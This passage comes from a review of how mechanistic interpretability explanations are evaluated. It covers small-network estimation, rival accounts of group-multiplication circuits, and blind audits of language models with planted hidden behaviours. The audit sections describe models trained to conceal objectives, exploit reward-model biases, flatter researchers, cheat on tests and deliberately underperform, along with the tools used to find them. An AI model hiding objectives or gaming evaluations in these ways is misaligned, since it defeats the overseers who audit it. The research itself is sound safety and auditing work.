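where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that change from wedge to wedge. In four of the wedges, knowing which of the two is larger is enough to show that the network always answers correctly. The other two wedges contain the line where x₀ and x₁ are equal, so there the network is reliable only if a₀ and a₁ are almost the same. They agree to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only in a thin sliver beside that line, and the geometry gives

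error rate ≈ 1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the measured error rate. The deduction takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

The surprise is also small. Checking the signs of the ten weights and whether each of the four weights in A is larger than 1 in size adds 14 bits. Comparing a₀ with a₁ in four wedges adds 4 bits, and their near-equality in the other two adds 11 bits each. The total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the calculation is nearly exact. *AlgZoo* says that 40 "plausibly" matches the optimisation that went into the network, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement, so "full understanding" is less precise here than the arithmetic makes it look.

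Checking every region would not work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the checks would soon contain more surprise than the weights could hold. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

### A good story about 432 parameters

For the largest of the three networks, ARC looked for meaningful activations, as most interpretability researchers would. They found that one entry of h holds approximately the largest number before the latest one. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum, and a third holds the amount by which the latest number falls short of the largest so far. Each of the other two holds the largest number so far, leaving out one particular earlier number, minus the latest number. Leaving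 out a number is a sensible way to find the second-largest, which is the maximum that remains when the largest is left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 entries in h and an accuracy of 99%.

In many papers, this would count as a successful explanation. By ARC's standard it is incomplete, because it covers only five of the 16 entries, and most of the other 11 have dense connections that are harder to read. The descriptions are also approximate, and the researchers have not worked out how the errors accumulate. So they can't deduce from their account that the network is right 95.3% of the time and not, say, 80%.

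Hilton challenged other researchers to produce an estimate for this network that matches sampling, which ARC would consider a major breakthrough. Readers who tried found more structure in the network. One described four of the entries quite accurately using the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network was always right when every input except the largest two was set to zero. Hilton encouraged them to turn such findings into an estimate of accuracy, which would require deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them.

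### Progress on networks that have learned nothing

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made more progress on networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate their average output without running them. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how the averages, variances and more complicated correlations change from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes reaching the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. These comparisons count only arithmetic operations. In practice, the method often takes longer than sampling because ARC has not optimised the code. The method also estimated the probability of some rare outputs that sampling would almost certainly have missed.

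These random networks have learned nothing, so doing well on them shows that the mathematics works, but not that anyone can explain learned behaviour. ARC compares them to the first step in a proof by induction, since every network starts out random, and hopes to update its estimates as training changes the weights. The current method assumes that the more complicated correlations matter little, but training can make some of them important.

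In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned the problem into a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that entrants write a program that receives a random network's weights and estimates its average outputs within a fixed computing budget. The lowest mean squared error wins. The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the next round opened on June 18 with 32 layers and $50,000 in prizes. The extra depth makes the problem harder because ARC's own methods break down as networks get deeper.

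This comes closer to the common task method than most interpretability benchmarks do, because organisers can check every estimate against the average of a very large number of runs. But entrants can achieve a low error without understanding the network, for example by sampling, which the rules allow. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore also offers discretionary prizes for the most useful algorithm. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC is less interested in entries that depend heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code written by language models.

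ARC hopes to find explanations of large networks, but expects them to be perhaps as long as the networks themselves and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use them to make estimates. Hilton concedes that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this. Doshi-Velez and Kim would presumably agree, since they defined interpretability by what a person can understand. Trained networks remain the goal, which AIcrowd calls "remarkably hard" on the contest page. ARC says in its announcement that even tiny trained networks are challenging.

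## Whether the evidence can single out one explanation

Researchers can inspect every weight of a small network and still disagree about what it computes. In 2023 two teams studied networks of the same design, trained on the same task, and described different algorithms. The task extends the modular addition that Nanda and colleagues had analysed. The network receives two permutations of five objects, a and b, and must name the permutation, written ab, that has the same effect as b followed by a. These permutations form what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses the same task, trains on 40% of the pairs and tests on the other 8,640.

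### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. A *representation* of a group gives each permutation g a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab. According to this account, the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

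score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible sum. The circular method for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

In their main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. One is a single number that records whether a permutation is even or odd, and the other uses 4 × 4 matrices. When the researchers removed the component of the neurons' activations that encodes the 4 × 4 matrix for ab, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, higher than the roughly 4.8 expected from guessing. But that component accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the relevant neurons, and they did not work out in detail how the neurons multiply 4 × 4 matrices.

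Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the even-or-odd case. They thought most neurons check for a particular move. With five cards in a row, suppose shuffle b takes the card in fifth place to some place k, and shuffle a then takes the card in place j to first place. In their example, a neuron adds two numbers. The first is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether j is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second depends on k in the same way, but with the sign reversed. The sum is zero exactly when j equals k, which means that the two shuffles together take the card from fifth place to first. The neuron fires only when the sum is positive, so its firing rules this move out. Another neuron, with the signs reversed, fires when this sum is negative. There are 25 possible moves of this kind, and knowing which ones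 occurred identifies the combined shuffle.

All the permutations that make a given move form a *coset*, and a group has other kinds of coset too. To find the cosets a neuron uses, Stander and colleagues calculated

concentration = (sum of the variances within each coset) / (variance over all permutations)

which is near zero if the neuron's response to one input is almost constant within each coset. Across 228 networks, trained on permutations of five or six objects, more than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 for some set of cosets, and the vast majority of those scored below a millionth. Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on five objects.

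These results could not show which account was better, because each team had measured the structure that its own account described. Chughtai and colleagues calculated how much of the network's activity matched the matrices, and Stander and colleagues calculated how constant it was on cosets. Stander and colleagues did not repeat all of the earlier ablations, but they showed that a network using cosets could produce output scores that correlate with the matrix formula, so the 84.8% fits both accounts. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the dispute as its opening example of why the field needs a way to audit results, since both papers had passed peer review.

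### Scoring an explanation with a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The 4 × 4 matrices rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. A neuron can track where one of these vectors goes by combining matrix entries, as in the first account. Its response is then the same for every permutation that sends the vector to the same place, so it is also constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's response to one input has this structure exactly when it has both properties found earlier.

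The new account also explained a long-standing puzzle about why networks learn one of this group's two 4 × 4 matrix representations much more often than the other. The1 more common representation's smallest set of vectors has five members, while the other's has ten. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the more common representation takes at least 25 neurons and the other at least 100.

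To score the explanations on a common scale, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs of how accurate a network must be.

1. A program uses the explanation and the network's weights to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds the best wrong answer's in the idealised network.
3. It calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
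4. If the lead is larger than this possible difference, the real network must be right. The share of pairs for which this holds is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

A false explanation can't raise this guarantee above the true accuracy. The proof must also be faster than running the network on every pair, or the explanation has saved no work. For 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, running every pair took an average of 2.20 seconds and gave the true accuracy of 100%. The proof based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average, while the proof based on cosets alone guaranteed 0%.

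The guarantee averaged 50.4% because it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with a 0% guarantee departed from the explanation in specific ways. Excluding the networks that departed from it raised the average to 91.7%. Yet all 100 networks had the properties that the first two teams had measured, so neither measurement would have revealed that some of them worked differently.

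The 0% guarantee is not strong evidence against the coset explanation. That explanation leaves many weights unspecified, so the program has to use the worst case for them, and a better proof might give a higher guarantee. Wu and colleagues accept that a poor guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, although a good one is strong evidence for it.

They also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the coset account, this time on networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 has no cosets that a network could use in this way.

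| Change to the network | Accuracy, permutations | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the encodings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one encoding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had an effect in the same direction in both kinds of network. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss in both, although Stander and colleagues had cited this effect as one that the matrix account did not predict. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them gave it little support because both kinds of network responded in the same way.

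### One small network, 45,702 explanations

The group dispute ended with a more complete account, which might suggest that enough work will always single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to list the candidate explanations. They call an explanation *identifiable*, a term borrowed from statistics, if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard.

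The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

They first listed every possible circuit and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. Of these, 85 gave the right answer every time. For each of the 85, they then looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

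They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons where interchange interventions always had the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 ways of matching the algorithms to the network, with at least one for each algorithm. Most of the 45,702 explanations are incompatible with one another, either because they describe different algorithms or because they place the same algorithm in different neurons.

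This total probably exaggerates the problem. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a circuit has few chances to fail. The circuit test also checks only whether a circuit can do the task alone, so Wang and colleagues' completeness test might eliminate many of the 85. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria along these lines, but report that preferring simpler explanations still left more than one.

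Larger networks and larger tasks had opposite effects on the number of explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. But when they kept the width at three and trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, probably because the network had fewer spare neurons to support alternative explanations. Language models are far larger and perform far more tasks, so it is hard to extrapolate to them from these experiments.

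Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. Each of these forms a circuit for the full network when joined to all the earlier layers. The problem therefore persists with more complicated inputs. However, they gave those last layers only three neurons each so that they could list the circuits, and telling zeros from ones is still an easy task.

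### Matching any algorithm to any network

An interchange intervention seems harder to pass by accident than a circuit test, because the network has to respond to each swap as the algorithm predicts. *From Groups to Rings* applies it to relatives of the group task and reports accuracies of at least 0.97 for networks trained on 11 algebraic systems. The meaning of such a score depends on how freely researchers can choose the match between network and algorithm.

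Distributed alignment search rotates a layer's activations to find the directions to swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if researchers can use any reversible transformation instead of a rotation. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all strings of text can.
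- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result holds because every input leaves a distinct pattern of activations, so a complicated enough transformation can recover the input from that pattern. It can then compute the algorithm's output after a swap and choose activations that make the network produce it. The transformation itself is then computing the algorithm that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a transformation from limited data.

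They therefore tried to learn such transformations, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights and a version of the task about Mary and John. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order the second time or in reverse. With an eight-layer neural network as the transformation, they achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy on randomly weighted models of every size, although these models can't do the task and the theorem doesn't cover them. On a different task, one of the three algorithms they tried never scored much above 50%, which they attribute to a transformation that was too small.

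Sutter and colleagues point out that the problem disappears if researchers allow only linear transformations, such as rotations. A high score is then informative because a low one is possible. With a linear transformation, accuracy on the largest Pythia model rose roughly in step with the model's learning of the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

Restricting the search to linear transformations assumes that models represent the relevant variables linearly, and researchers have found some that models represent nonlinearly. If a researcher finds no match, the proposed algorithm may be wrong, or the match may need a different kind of transformation. The linear transformation also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and admit that they can't formally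 justify their inclination to trust the linear results. Researchers who train probes had the same debate about how complex a probe should be, and never settled it.

Testing the transformation on unfamiliar inputs is a more practical safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear transformation did badly on the new names. MIB's private prompts for this task also contain new names, so a transformation that has only memorised names should score poorly on the leaderboard, but one that has learned a general rule the model doesn't use may still score well.

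### Explanations as estimates

In their dead salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, so they ask researchers to state the alternative explanations and how uncertain they are. Researchers made such comparisons with the networks that add modulo 53 and with the untrained Pythia models. In both cases, they ran the usual test on a network for which the explanation had to be false and got much the same result. A score of 100% on a trained model is not evidence for an algorithm if untrained models also score 100%.

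Uncertainty is harder to state because it has two sources. Results can vary with the choice of prompts and training runs, and researchers can estimate that variation by repeating the experiment. But several explanations may also fit the results, however much data of the same kind researchers collect. Méloux and colleagues tested their XOR network on every combination of inputs, and thousands of explanations still fitted. An error bar based on repeated samples would have been tiny, and would not have accounted for the other explanations.

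*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* therefore asks researchers to state the exact quantity they want to know and to describe all the hypotheses that their evidence can't distinguish. It illustrates the problem with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, more texts in which every doctor is male would not show whether the neuron in the translation example represents "doctor" or "male".

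For a large model, nobody can list all the hypotheses that fit the evidence, but researchers can report the rival hypotheses they tested and failed to exclude. Doing so would have made the group dispute easier to follow.

### Accepting more than one explanation

Another response is that explanations don't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Someone who wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept several explanations, provided each correctly predicts the effects of interventions that weren't used to find it.

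This condition excludes some bad explanations, such as the non-linear match that failed on new names. It also clarifies how rival circuits conflict. Suppose two of the 85 XOR circuits differ by one neuron. If the claim is only that each circuit can compute XOR alone, it is true of both. If the claim is that the network relies on every neuron in the circuit, a researcher can test it by removing the neuron found in only one of them. The network should then stop computing XOR correctly if the explanation that includes that neuron is right, and continue to compute it correctly if the other is right.

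But correct predictions alone cannot single out one explanation. The interventions on the permutation networks gave the results that the coset account predicted, but they gave the same results in networks that could not have been using cosets. A new intervention helps to choose between explanations only if they predict different results for it.

Explanations that agree on every intervention tried so far may still disagree on one that matters in practice. A circuit for the Mary and John task that includes the Name Movers but not their backups could predict GPT-2's ordinary answers well. But someone who relied on it to stop the behaviour would switch off only the Name Movers, and the backups would take over.

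## Tests on language models with a planted behaviour

The InterpBench networks have known circuits, but they are tiny and each does a single task. With a full-sized language model, researchers can instead train in an unusual behaviour, such as favouring one country's interests, and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. The investigators get a set of tools and a limited budget, and their score depends on whether they name the behaviour. The researchers know which behaviour they trained in, but not the mechanism behind it.

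Researchers call these models *model organisms*. *On model organisms* explains that biologists use the term for naturally occurring organisms they consider representative of others, and distinguish these from the mutants they engineer. A language model with a planted behaviour is closer to a mutant. A method that finds the planted behaviour might still miss one that arose during ordinary training.

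### The blind auditing game of 2025

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three identified the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams could find the objective by inspecting which sparse autoencoder features were active.

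This is a better result for autoencoders than their scores on MIB or AxBench, but it doesn't show that the teams needed autoencoders. Marks and colleagues also used methods that require no access to a model's internals. In one, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else. In another game that year, investigators without access to internals could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, so the usefulness of such access may depend on the behaviour.

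Four teams and one model are too few to rank tools, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the investigation. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, which can repeat it as often as needed. Anthropic has also tested its pre-release audits in a blind game with three models trained to sabotage and two ordinary models.

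### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench, released in February 2026, applies the agent version to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include inventing citations about AI safety, defending the dignity of inanimate objects, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit it.

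They trained half of the models on *demonstrations*, 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, and 3,000 ordinary conversations. They trained the other half on *synthetic documents*, 40,000 invented reports in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour during tests, and then told these models that they were PRISM-4. After either kind of training, many models readily admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the investigation too easy. Further training made these admissions much rarer, and one of the two methods worked better than the other.

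The investigator is a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target and change the target's general instructions. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigation 16 times for each combination of target model and set of tools, so each success rate for the whole benchmark is based on 896 runs.

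| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

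The three best tools are all black-box methods in which a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them on the target and gives the investigator all the answers. Without the helper model, the same methods were no better than ordinary chat.

The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The logit lens translates a middle layer's activations into words as if they came from the last layer. Whether these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The next table shows the average change in success, in percentage points, from adding one of them.

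| How the behaviour was planted | Weaker training against disclosure | Stronger training against disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Demonstrations | Less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

A benchmark built only from the models in the first cell would have suggested that white-box tools help. But on the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with the stronger training against disclosure, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

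### Evidence the investigator does not use

Extra information should not lower a perfect investigator's score, because the investigator could ignore it. The AuditBench agent is not perfect, and Sheshadri and colleagues describe a *tool-to-agent gap*, in which a tool produces informative output but doesn't help the agent find the answer. They give three reasons for this gap.

The agent may hardly use the tool it is given. When it was able to have the target model continue raw text, it never did so in two thirds of runs. It found behaviours in only about 15% of runs, while the version with generated prompts revealed the same behaviours reliably.

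A tool can also divert the agent from a better strategy. Petri's standard tests concentrate on a few dramatic situations, such as opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries asked about ideas taken from them, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead.

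Finally, the agent may see relevant evidence without forming the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The evidence did sometimes help. One model, trained on documents, was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs by chatting with the model, and in eight with an autoencoder, whose features for AI governance led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two black-box tools that used generated prompts. The autoencoder had found real evidence, but the agent was more reliable with the black-box tools, which don't look inside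 the model.

The AuditBench percentages therefore measure a tool together with one agent and one way of presenting the tool's output. A more capable investigator might narrow the gap. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the autoencoder and oracle outputs heavily before the agent could use them, so a low score may partly reflect unfinished engineering.

### What internals add to the model's own explanation

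An investigator with a white-box tool may succeed because the tool reveals something new, or because the model would have revealed the behaviour without it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by controlling what the model explains about itself. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions about inputs with ten labelled fields. For example, one set of copies decides whether to buy a car from fields such as colour and horsepower. Each copy follows its own hidden rule based on one to four of the fields.

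A third of the copies also learned to explain their real rule. Another third learned to give a confident explanation based on fields that played no part in the decision, and the rest learned no explanation. An agent saw ten inputs and the model's answers, sometimes with the output of one tool, and wrote the rule it inferred. A second language model then applied that rule to 90 further inputs, and the score was the share of the model's answers it predicted correctly.

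Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much a tool can raise the best possible score:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, measured in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's answer to a new input once the examples, the explanation and the new input are known. If I is 0.005, the gain is at most five percentage points. If the explanation already contains everything in the tool's output, both I and the gain are zero.

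When the model gave its real rule, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When its explanation was false or missing, gradient-based methods improved predictions by three to five points, while the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Further analysis suggested that gradients track which fields affect the decision, while the other tools mostly reflect which fields are in the prompt and their values. For example, a feature for "red" will be active whenever the car is red, even if the rule doesn't depend on colour.

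Zhong and colleagues argue that such negative results are informative because the test is unusually easy. A method that can't recover a rule with four fields seems unlikely to uncover a subtle objective in a much larger model. This argument assumes that planting a behaviour doesn't make it harder to recover.

### Traces of the planting

There is better evidence that planting can make a behaviour too easy to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 model organisms with the models from which researchers had made them. They ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated texts and, for each of the first five token positions j, calculated

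δ(j) = average of [h(j) after training − h(j) before training]

where h(j) is the activation at a middle layer. If training had changed only how the model handles one topic, this average should carry little information about that topic. For a model trained on false facts about baking, however, it translated into words such as "culinary". When they added the difference back to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about baking a cake.

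An agent with these results did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat, and over 30 times better at identifying details. Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the trace, because every training example had the same subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, but the model sometimes learned the behaviour less well.

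Traces can also appear in a model's ordinary output. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a research note from June 2026, examined 18,584 texts written by smaller Qwen versions of the document-trained AuditBench models. About 15% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker, although nobody had told the models they were PRISM-4. In a sample of 300 of these texts, 41% answered prompts that had nothing to do with AI. The model trained to flatter its users, for example, credited PRISM-4 and its personalised praise when asked what had inspired an author to write a book.

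These leaks probably help to explain the best score in AuditBench. Having the target continue raw text revealed the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, and a model that recites its training documents is likely to describe its own behaviour. The method may not work as well if the developer has kept the behaviour out of the training documents. The explanation is uncertain because Arcadia Alignment measured the leaks on Qwen, while the main AuditBench results come from Llama.

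The note also reported that model organisms follow instructions less well than the original models, have less coherent preferences and sometimes produce broken reasoning. One of AuditBench's developers replied that they had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, which probably explained the broken reasoning. Another reader thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, because a model trained to be poetic can't be expected to follow every instruction precisely. But this reader agreed that the planted behaviours were too conspicuous for a good test of auditing.

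### The Model Organism Lottery

In July 2026 Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting matters when the behaviour stays the same. They trained small language models to have one of three harmless habits: believing false claims about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in any discussion of military matters. A habit that appears more often may be easier to detect, so they adjusted the training until all models trained to have the same habit showed it about equally often in response to relevant prompts. With few exceptions, the rates were within six percentage points of a common reference.

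Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 models, some on demonstrations, some on synthetic documents and some by *preference training*, in which the model sees two answers and becomes more likely to give the preferred one. In the most realistic method, they changed some of the data in the original developer's preference training, so the habit arose with the model's other tendencies instead of being added afterwards. They also made 96 *distilled* models by training an ordinary model to imitate the answers of one that already had the habit.

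Four white-box methods then looked for the habits: activation oracles, the logit lens, steering with activation differences, and the Jacobian lens. The *Jacobian lens* estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, now or later, across many contexts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute for each layer L the matrix

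J(L) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(L, t)

over a thousand prompts and every later or equal position t′. Multiplying an activation by J(L) estimates its effect on the last layer, which the model's usual output step converts into scores for words. In a model trained to appease biased reward models, the lens revealed "reward" and "bias", and in one disposed to write malicious code, "secretly" and "trick".

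Activation oracles gave the following results. The percentages are how often an investigator, who didn't know the habit, identified it from the oracle's answers.

| How the model acquired the habit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Altered data in the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Imitating a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
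| Imitating a model with preference training | 5.6% |

A researcher could therefore report that oracles find a habit often or hardly ever, depending on which models they chose to test. This is difficult to correct for because the ranking of training methods by how easily oracles found the habit varied between habits, and sometimes between base models. Regenerating the training data with a different procedure also changed how easy the submarine habit was to find, but shuffling the training examples made little difference in the models where this was tested.

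Adding unrelated data was a less reliable remedy than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the planted behaviour substantially harder to find in two, substantially easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. Most of the best results also required comparison with the original model, but an auditor examining a released model may not have a version without the behaviour.

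The study used models with about a billion parameters and harmless planted behaviours, so the size of these differences may not carry over to deception in a large model. Szablewski and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of the main comparison because they produced so little usable signal. The results still show that a white-box tool's score depends on both the quality of the tool and how the target model was built.

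The tools are also changing. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) reported in *Activation Oracles* that an oracle identified a secret word in 21% of tests, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, although they had never trained it on models with planted behaviours. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (June 2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracles still gave vague or invented answers. Oracles are also hard to evaluate, because they may reconstruct the prompt from the activations and answer from that. New training made them easier to use but only slightly more capable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) reported preliminary results in *Circuits Updates* for a version of the Jacobian lens that more reliably finds the intermediate values in a model's reasoning.

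### Building better targets

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on several behaviours, training methods and base models, and matching how strongly the models show each behaviour. They also suggest including distilled models, because these were at least as hard to interpret as the most realistic ones and took far fewer resources to make.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, add that the rest of the model should stay close to the original. They propose checking its knowledge, conversation quality, reasoning style and whether its activations reveal the training topic. When they applied these checks to 80 of the Pando models that had learned no explanation, conversation quality had fallen to 86% of the original's and the score for natural reasoning to 47%. Preference training on the same rules reversed much of this decline. The models whose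 general abilities improved most also tended to be those whose rules became easier to recover with the logit lens, so some of Pando's negative results may reflect damage to its models.

Realistic targets may not always be harder. In the Lottery models, the most realistic training usually hid a habit from activation oracles, but Wang, Bau and Wallace found that the logit lens read habits more easily in models that had kept more of their general ability. They then trained models to make biased medical decisions and had an agent audit 163 of these models. The Jacobian lens revealed more of a bias against giving Asian patients full doses in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). For a tendency to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, it revealed less in models that were better at conversation (−0.40). These are only correlations, and because they differ in sign, they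 don't show whether to raise or lower a score to account for realism.

For training, Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend preference training followed by averaging the weights with those of the original model:

final weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

In one model that offered young patients overly aggressive treatment, setting q to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before. Lower values brought the model's medical accuracy still closer to that of the original, but at 0.6 the bias became too weak to count as successfully planted. The researchers advise against mixing in general conversations by default, because the models picked up the style of those conversations and reasoned less like the original. Their checks are proxies, and they acknowledge that developers could optimise for these checks without making the models more realistic.

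Another approach is to use behaviours that nobody planted. In November 2026 Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small, random share of the adjustable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more readily. Their measure is

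recovered elicitability = behaviour score with a limited share of weights / behaviour score with all of them

They first distinguished five model organisms from their controls, which ten prompting attacks had failed to do. They then did the same for seven AuditBench models chosen because they clearly showed their behaviours. Next they tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. An earlier search through many prompts had found these false claims, but no prompt that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights adjustable, the measure was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

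Auditors can use the method only to confirm a behaviour they already suspect, because they have to supply examples of it. Kane and colleagues also did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. Natural behaviours like this one avoid the artefacts of planting, but researchers can't be as sure whether a model has them as when they planted the behaviour themselves. For example, a search that finds no angry outbursts doesn't prove that the model never has them.

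## Practical usefulness as the measure of progress

Researchers plant behaviours in models to get tests with known answers. They can also judge an explanation by what it helps people do, such as find or correct a fault in a network. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that an engineer would judge interpretability this way, and that by this standard the field had produced few competitive tools.

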